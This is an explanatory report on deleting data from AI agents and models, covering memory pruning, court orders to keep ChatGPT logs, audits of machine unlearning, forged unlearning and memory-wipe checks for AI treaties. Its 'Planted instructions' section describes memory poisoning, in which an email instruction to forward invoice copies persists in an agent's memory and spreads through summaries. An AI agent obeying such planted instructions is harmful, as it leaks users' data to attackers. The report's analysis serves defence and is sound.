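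Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, there is room for two records, and the user asks the agent to book a restaurant. A preference for quiet restaurants, with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, scores 0.76. Yesterday's question about trains, with values of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, scores 0.42. A penicillin allergy that the user mentioned two years ago, with all three values at 0.1, scores 0.10, so the system deletes it.

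Although similarity to the current question is a good basis for retrieving records, a low score is a poor reason to delete a record permanently, because the next question may be about another subject, such as medicine, and require that record. A developer could exempt certain kinds of record from deletion or move low-scoring ones to slower storage.

The score also doesn't measure how much harm a record could do if it leaked. A password that an agent uses every day would score high on both recency and frequency. Pruning for usefulness and deleting for privacy therefore need separate rules, and a secret needs an expiry date that frequent use doesn't extend.

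### Planted instructions

An agent that reads email and web pages may store an instruction that an attacker has hidden in one of them. Experiments in 2025 showed that attackers could get false records into an agent's memory without direct access to it. In 2026, researchers found that unauthorised behaviour continued after they cleaned up compromised agents in the standard way. A restarted agent can retrieve the same memory and act on it again. The behaviour stopped only when the researchers purged the memory.

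Routine pruning is unlikely to remove a record planted by an attacker. A rule that deletes rarely used records will keep a planted one that matches common tasks, because the agent retrieves it often. A rule that deletes records that make tasks fail will keep an instruction to forward a copy of each invoice, because the agent still pays the invoices correctly. Experience-following, the tendency of agents to imitate records that closely resemble their current task, increases the harm. In 2025 experiments by Xiong and colleagues, adding errors to a driving agent's starting memory caused its performance to drop rapidly within 500 tasks. Those errors were random, and an attacker could choose ones that are harder to notice.

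Expiry dates would help more, as long as copies inherit them. Suppose an agent keeps anything it learns from a website for 30 days and then deletes it. If it summarizes a page on day 29 and dates the summary from that day, an instruction from the page can last another 30 days, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

Deleting the whole memory is the safest response to an attack, but it destroys everything useful the agent has learned. A system that records where each memory came from could delete only the memories that came from a suspect email, along with any summaries and saved tasks based on them. It could also refuse to treat text from outside sources as instructions, however many times the agent has copied it. Both measures depend on keeping the record of the source attached when a model rewrites the text.

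### When a court wants the deleted chats

Deleting a poisoned memory can destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in and what the agent did. A company may need old records to settle a dispute with a customer, and courts can require them.

OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organisations. According to CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely*, the plaintiffs argued that deleted chats might show users trying to obtain paywalled articles. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether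 deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. If they did, routine deletion would have biased the evidence in OpenAI's favour.

The order covered users of ChatGPT's free version and most of its paid plans, as well as business customers who used OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand sweeping and unnecessary and said it conflicted with the company's privacy promises. The court within days refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

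OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the privacy objection is strong. Almost none of the users had any connection with the case, and many had presumably deleted their chats because the chats were sensitive. The order also created a large store of such chats that someone could try to steal.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news organisations had named. A user in Ohio who deleted a chat in June 2025 could therefore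 expect OpenAI to still hold it after the order ended.

### Keeping evidence out of the agent's reach

The surest way to avoid such conflicts is not to store the data. The order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers. Storing nothing also protects against theft, but it leaves investigators with nothing to examine if an agent does something harmful. It also doesn't suit an agent that has to remember its user to be useful.

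A developer can instead move a deleted record out of the agent's memory and into a separate archive. OpenAI did something similar with the preserved chats, which it stored in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The agent can't retrieve records from such an archive, so prompts can't extract them and instructions planted in them can't affect it. But anyone who broke into the archive would find the record along with everyone else's. The archive therefore needs its own expiry dates, and a lawyer or investigator would have to state a reason to extend them.

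Preserving less data also helps. The later agreement covers only a list of accounts, which is a much narrower duty than keeping everyone's chats, but the plaintiffs first had to know which accounts to ask about. Nobody may know that at the start of an investigation, so a court or company could preserve everything for a few weeks and then lift the hold on whatever it doesn't need.

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know that a deletion happened. A log can record who asked for it, when, and which tiers the system cleaned, without keeping the deleted text. The developer could add a fingerprint of the text, a short value computed from it, so that an investigator who finds a copy elsewhere can confirm the match. A plain fingerprint would be unsafe for the door code, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 four-digit codes and find the one that matched. Computing the fingerprint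 with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Backups are often too cumbersome to edit, so a system can instead encrypt all of a user's records, including the summaries, index and cached answers, with a key used only for that user. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, wherever it is stored. During a lawsuit, the developer could remove the key from the agent's servers and leave it with an independent custodian, who would destroy it when the case ended. The custodian would still have to prove that no copy of the key remained.

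## Proving that data or weights were deleted

An empty disk doesn't prove that a custodian has destroyed an encryption key, because the custodian could have copied the key elsewhere first. Most deletion software only reports success or failure, and the owner of the data has to trust the report. Better evidence is sometimes possible, but the kind needed depends on who is asking and what they want deleted.

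### Orders, erasure requests and treaties

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC had alleged that the company misled its customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Its order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Deleting a whole model avoids the difficulty of judging what the weights still contain after unlearning, and the main risk is that a copy survives.

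A person who uses the right to erasure under European law usually wants a narrower deletion, in which the company keeps its model but has to remove what the model learned from that person's data. The person can't inspect the weights, only send inputs and read the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, assume that a company may train honestly but only pretend to unlearn, since real unlearning can make its model worse.

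Some earlier checks relied on planted markers. The user adds a few altered examples to their data, such as photos with a small white square and a wrong label, so that the model learns to give the wrong label whenever the square appears. If it stops doing so after the deletion request, the user concludes that the company has complied. But approximate unlearning methods remove such markers much faster than they remove ordinary examples, so the marker can disappear while the model still retains what it learned from the real photos. *SMS* instead hides an identifier in the real examples without changing their labels. The test then uses the same examples the user wants deleted, but the company has to train the model in a special way from the start.

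States that agreed to limit AI would have to check on each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. A treaty might require a state to delete a banned model, or to show that its machines aren't secretly storing one. Inspectors could then be checking a government that controls the building and everyone in it.

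Evidence of deletion can support three claims: that someone ran an agreed procedure, that a particular model no longer reflects the data, or that a particular machine holds no copy.

### A model that is hard to tell from a retrained one

For a model, the usual standard is that an observer can hardly tell it from a reference model trained without the data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a precise version of this standard that comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about the data behind it. For every yes-or-no test that an observer could run on a model, it requires

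Pr[test flags the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[test flags the reference model] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. The probabilities reflect the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning.

Suppose a test flags 10 percent of reference models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it can flag at most 1.105 × 10 + 0.1, or about 11.2 percent, of unlearned models. An observer who initially thought a model was equally likely to be unlearned or retrained could be at most about 53 percent sure it was unlearned after seeing it flagged. With ε = 2, the limit rises to 74 percent and the observer could become 88 percent sure. With ε = 5, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer restricts this test.

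Most algorithms with a proven guarantee of this kind need a convex training problem, in which the training error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl. Simple models such as logistic regression can meet this condition. Removing a record then shifts the bottom of the bowl by an amount with a provable limit, and the algorithm adds enough random noise to the weights to hide any remaining difference. A neural network's error has many separate valleys, and deleting one record might lead training into a different one.

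A few recent methods offer guarantees for neural networks. One, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues call model clipping, repeatedly adds noise to the weights while keeping their overall size below a limit, then repairs the model by training it on the retained data. Another, rewind-to-delete, adds noise once at the end, but its proof assumes that every training step uses the entire training set. Developers train large language models on small batches, so the proof doesn't cover these models.

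Developers can also get an exact guarantee by dividing the data before training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the SISA method, in which the developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain everything. However, each model learns from much less data, so the combined system is usually less accurate.

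None of these guarantees covers information that the model also learned from other data. If a developer perfectly removes 1,000 virology papers from a model, it can still contain the same information from textbooks outside the forget set. The reference model would contain that information too, so the unlearned model would meet the standard. This is acceptable if the aim is to honour a scientist's request to withdraw the papers, but not if it is to keep the model from helping someone make a pathogen.

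### Checking a claimed guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can show when a claimed ε is too low. They divide some of the data into batches, choose half of the batches at random, train a model on those and the retain set, and then make it unlearn the chosen batches. An auditor receives the resulting model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If unlearning worked, the auditor should do about as well as chance. The more correct guesses the auditor makes over repeated runs, the higher ε must be.

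The audit tested a small image classifier with 4,500 images that might or might not have been in its training data. It showed with 95 percent confidence that ε was at least 81.5 for a model that had simply trained further on the retain set, and at least 79.5 for gradient ascent. Values this high mean that a method provides essentially no statistical protection. The audit found only very small values for model clipping and rewind-to-delete.

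The worst result, 142.5, came from a method that has a proven guarantee for convex problems. The researchers had applied it to a neural network, where the proof doesn't hold. Before accepting a certificate, a regulator therefore has to check that its conditions were met as well as which algorithm was used.

A low figure from the audit is much weaker evidence than a high one. Model clipping scored about 0 even when the researchers set its permitted ε to 100,000, which makes the formal guarantee worthless. The method may protect data far better than its proof shows, or the auditor may have missed something. On a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent scored only 0.17, although the same method failed badly on images. The audit also requires dozens of complete training runs, which nobody could afford for a leading language model.

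Other tests, including the relearning attacks described earlier, have similar limits. According to Xue and colleagues, a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a company could publish only the results that suit it. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the tests itself after the company has handed over the model.

### The same weights with and without the data

Even a sound guarantee describes an algorithm, and someone who receives only a file of weights can't tell which algorithm produced it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights can never show this, because training with a record and training without it can produce identical weights.

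The argument depends on each training step averaging the changes that a small batch of examples would make to the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch of three examples would change it by 2, 4 and 6, for an average of 4. If the last example is Ana's, the company could replace the batch with three examples from other people that would change the weight by 3, 4 and 5. The average is still 4, so the model ends up with the same weight.

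Ana now asks for her data to be deleted. The company leaves the model unchanged and edits its training log to list the second batch. An inspector who repeats the step finds no error in the log, and the company could have trained the same final model without Ana's data. Under a definition based only on weights, the model has both learned from Ana's data and unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. They compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick was used.

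A real network has many weights, so an exact match is hard to find unless the data contains duplicates. Thudi and colleagues tested approximate matches on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step involving a chosen image, they sampled many batches without it and kept the one whose resulting weights were closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about 0.000001. Larger batches worked better because the averages of large random samples tend to be similar.

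Researchers disagree about whether an inspector would notice such a distance. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so the inspector has to tolerate some error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than those from hardware, which makes the forgeries easy to detect. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that the chance of finding a suitable replacement example by random sampling is vanishingly small under fairly general conditions. It still describes forging as a serious threat, because a company could construct a replacement deliberately.

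These replies weaken the attack but not the main argument. They assume that the inspector has a detailed training log, but Thudi and colleagues' point is about the finished weights. It needs only one case in which two datasets lead to the same model, and a duplicate record provides one. An inspector can still use the weights to detect failed unlearning. If a model recites a long random password that appeared only in Ana's messages, it almost certainly learned from them. But no property of the weights can prove that a model didn't learn from the messages, so Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only offer auditable evidence that it ran a particular procedure.

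### Proving that a procedure ran

Cryptography can provide evidence of deletion without revealing the data or the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation was correct while keeping the inputs secret. The first party has already published a commitment to those inputs, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if they were changed.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to retraining. The company publishes commitments to its training data and its model. When Ana asks the company to delete her records, it marks each one with a 0 in a hidden table, which makes the training program ignore them. The company retrains the model, publishes a commitment to the new weights, and produces a proof that these weights came from running the agreed program on the committed data with Ana's records masked. Ana can check the proof without seeing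 anyone else's data, and other people can't learn how many records she withdrew. The table can also mask part of a record, such as a face in a photo.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes an earlier system of this kind. The system stores the records as fingerprints in two lists, one for training data and one for unlearned data, and the company must prove that it updated both correctly.

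A proof of retraining doesn't by itself prevent forging, because the company could choose batches that imitate the effect of Ana's records. Wang and colleagues therefore require the company to draw the batches with a random function whose output anyone can verify. Random batches don't help if someone else contributed a near-copy of Ana's photo, because the copy has almost the same effect in any batch. The researchers' system can detect such copies by comparing how each example would change the weights. Someone then has to decide whether Ana's right extends to a photo that another person supplied.

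These proofs take far more computation than the training itself. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider proofs of full retraining impractical and prove a simpler edit instead. In their setting, a company has distributed a model to people's phones, and each copy has adapted to its user. The company wants every copy to forget certain data but isn't allowed to see the adapted weights. It publishes a list of the weights that matter most for that data. Each phone sets those weights to zero, adjusts the others by a fixed formula to limit the damage, and proves that it did both.

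For an image model, the proof took about two hours to generate and occupied about 400 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining, which would therefore take over 2,000 years. The edit worked less well on a small language model trained on computer code, which recovered only about 70 percent of its original accuracy.

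The larger problem is that a developer can flawlessly prove that it followed a poor procedure. It could prove that it had applied RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, exactly as published, but fine-tuning on ten harmless passages would still restore much of the hazardous knowledge. A proof of retraining is stronger because the procedure is sound, but it has the same gap as the statistical guarantees because the new model may have learned the same facts from other records.

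The proof also covers only the committed weights. The company could retrain a model, prove that it had done so, and continue serving customers with the old one. Attestation of the running software, described earlier, could show which model a particular machine is using. The proof would not reveal a copy on a second machine or in a backup. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't stop a company with direct access to people's data from secretly passing it to someone else.

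### Filling a machine's memory

If the question is whether a machine still holds a copy, an inspector can sometimes answer it without trusting the machine's software or chips. The method, proof of secure erasure, relies on the fact that memory has a limited size:

1. The inspector sends the machine enough random numbers to fill all of its memory.
2. The machine writes them over everything it holds.
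3. The inspector picks locations at random and demands their contents within a short time limit.

Nobody can compress random numbers, so a machine that stores all of them has no room left for anything else. A cheat has to leave out some of the numbers to keep a secret file. If the file takes up a fraction f of the memory and the inspector makes n independent challenges,

chance of catching the cheat = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

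If the cheat holds back 1 percent, each challenge has a 99 percent chance of missing the gap. The chance that 500 challenges all miss it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the inspector catches the cheat about 99.3 percent of the time. The table applies the formula to a machine with 1,000 gigabytes of memory.

| Memory held back | Caught by 500 challenges | Caught by 5,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|
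| 10 GB (1 percent) | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 1 GB (0.1 percent) | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 GB (0.01 percent) | 4.9% | 39.3% |

At 16 bits per weight, 10 gigabytes holds a model with five billion weights, while 0.1 gigabytes would hold the virology module from the GRAM experiments. Small amounts of retained data are therefore much harder to rule out. Even thousands of challenges would almost certainly miss a 32-byte encryption key, so destroying the key to an encrypted model is harder to prove than deleting the model itself.

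The inspector also has to allow for honest errors. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a cosmic ray can flip a bit and look like cheating. If every error counted as a treaty violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if the inspector excused them all, a cheat could always blame a malfunction. By the formula, a cheat who holds back 1 percent would fail about five of the 500 challenges, and an inspector who forgives one wrong answer would still catch that cheat about 96 percent of the time.

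### Amodo's memory wipes

Sending the random numbers can be slow. A full rack of AI servers needs about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours over a link of 400 gigabits per second. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design therefore had the machine generate the numbers itself in its 2026 tests, using a short starting value sent by the inspector. But a cheat could then keep the starting value, discard the numbers, and recalculate each one when needed.

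To prevent this, Amodo used a construction by Bursuc and colleagues in which each number depends on earlier ones. In simplified form,

number at location n = H(n, numbers at certain earlier locations),

where H is a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. A cheat who has discarded the earlier numbers must recalculate them first. The inspector asks only for numbers that take a long chain of calculations to rebuild.

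Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond. Its processor could calculate about 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within the limit. Rebuilding a missing number took at least 65,536 hashes, so a cheat would answer too late. Hardware 1.6 times as fast would remove this margin, so the inspector has to know how fast the machine can calculate hashes. A shorter limit would restore the margin, and one millisecond is much longer than the roughly 100 nanoseconds it takes to read a number from memory.

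This security makes the process slower, because the machine has to calculate many intermediate numbers that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes with one large chain would have meant calculating more than 2,000 times as many numbers as the memory could hold, which would have taken about 61 hours. Amodo instead divided the memory into many smaller sections, each with a chain just long enough to prevent cheating. It estimated from tests on NVIDIA H200 hardware that a newer GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. This estimate corrects earlier results that left out part of the security requirement.

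Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive could in theory write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second over the whole drive, so filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help. Data centres could also keep the disks apart from the processors, so that inspectors could wipe the processors' memory more often.

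A machine can't wipe all of its memory, because it needs some to hold a minimal operating system, drivers and working space while it does the wiping. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. On large systems it expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped. That is tiny compared with the weights of a leading model, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but it could hold ten GRAM virology modules or a very large number of private messages. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it. Disks may also have spare capacity that ordinary writes don't reach, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

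### Why every machine has to be wiped at once

Suppose a data centre has two servers, with a banned model on server B. The inspector wipes server A on Monday, and it passes. That night the owner copies the model from B to A. On Tuesday the inspector wipes B, which also passes, but the model is still on A. The same trick works between two disks in one server. To prevent this, the inspector has to fill every device before starting the challenges, without letting the owner know which device will be challenged next.

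Simultaneous wiping isn't enough if the machines can reach memory outside the group. Server A could keep the banned model, store its share of the random numbers on a hidden server, and fetch them when the inspector asks. Cankaya estimates that fetching a number from another server takes one to two microseconds, compared with up to about 0.2 microseconds from local memory. Amodo's limit of one millisecond would allow hundreds of these fetches, so it can't expose this trick. A much tighter limit might, but it would require a timing device very close to the server, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from another's. For now, physically disconnecting the machines from everything outside the group is more dependable.

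Wiping a group of machines is disruptive because every machine has to stop work for at least the time it takes to fill the slowest memory, and its owner then has to reload the software and models it is allowed to run. Inspectors could limit the interruption by dividing a data centre into isolated groups of machines and wiping one group at a time, as long as nothing can move between groups unmonitored.

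Repeating a wipe partly makes up for the low chance that any single wipe finds hidden data. Cankaya assumes that a state which breaks an agreement wants to avoid detection, so the inspector needs to catch it only once. If each wipe has a 39 percent chance of finding a hidden gigabyte, six wipes have a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once, provided the state hides it every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

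### Copies elsewhere

The different kinds of evidence can't replace each other, because each supports a separate claim.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical guarantee, with its conditions met | This model is hard to tell from one trained without the data | The model learned the same facts from other data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company ran the stated procedure on the committed data and weights | The procedure doesn't remove the knowledge, or the company still uses the old model |
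| Memory wipe | These machines had almost no room for a copy when the inspector tested them | The owner reloaded the model an hour later |

In every row of the table, someone may also have another copy. Everalbum could have completely wiped all its servers and still had a copy of its face-recognition model on a laptop. All ordinary data has this problem, because copying a file doesn't change the original.

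Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) investigates whether a server could use this to prove that it has definitively deleted someone's data, with a protocol similar to the best-known scheme for quantum key distribution. Even if this became practical, it could prove deletion only for data that the server had received in quantum form. A model's weights exist as ordinary numbers while it trains and runs, so its owner can copy them at any point.

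For ordinary data, an inspector has to look for signs that the data was copied before it was deleted. Cankaya proposes devices on a data centre's network links that record fingerprints of all traffic, and guards who monitor who enters and what they touch. If these were in place before a model was trained, the inspector could check whether anything the size of its weights had ever left. States that may one day want to prove they have deleted a model would need to accept this monitoring before they train it, because otherwise they would have had time to make a copy. The FTC had no such record for Everalbum, so its order had to rely on a sworn statement and the threat of prosecution for lying.
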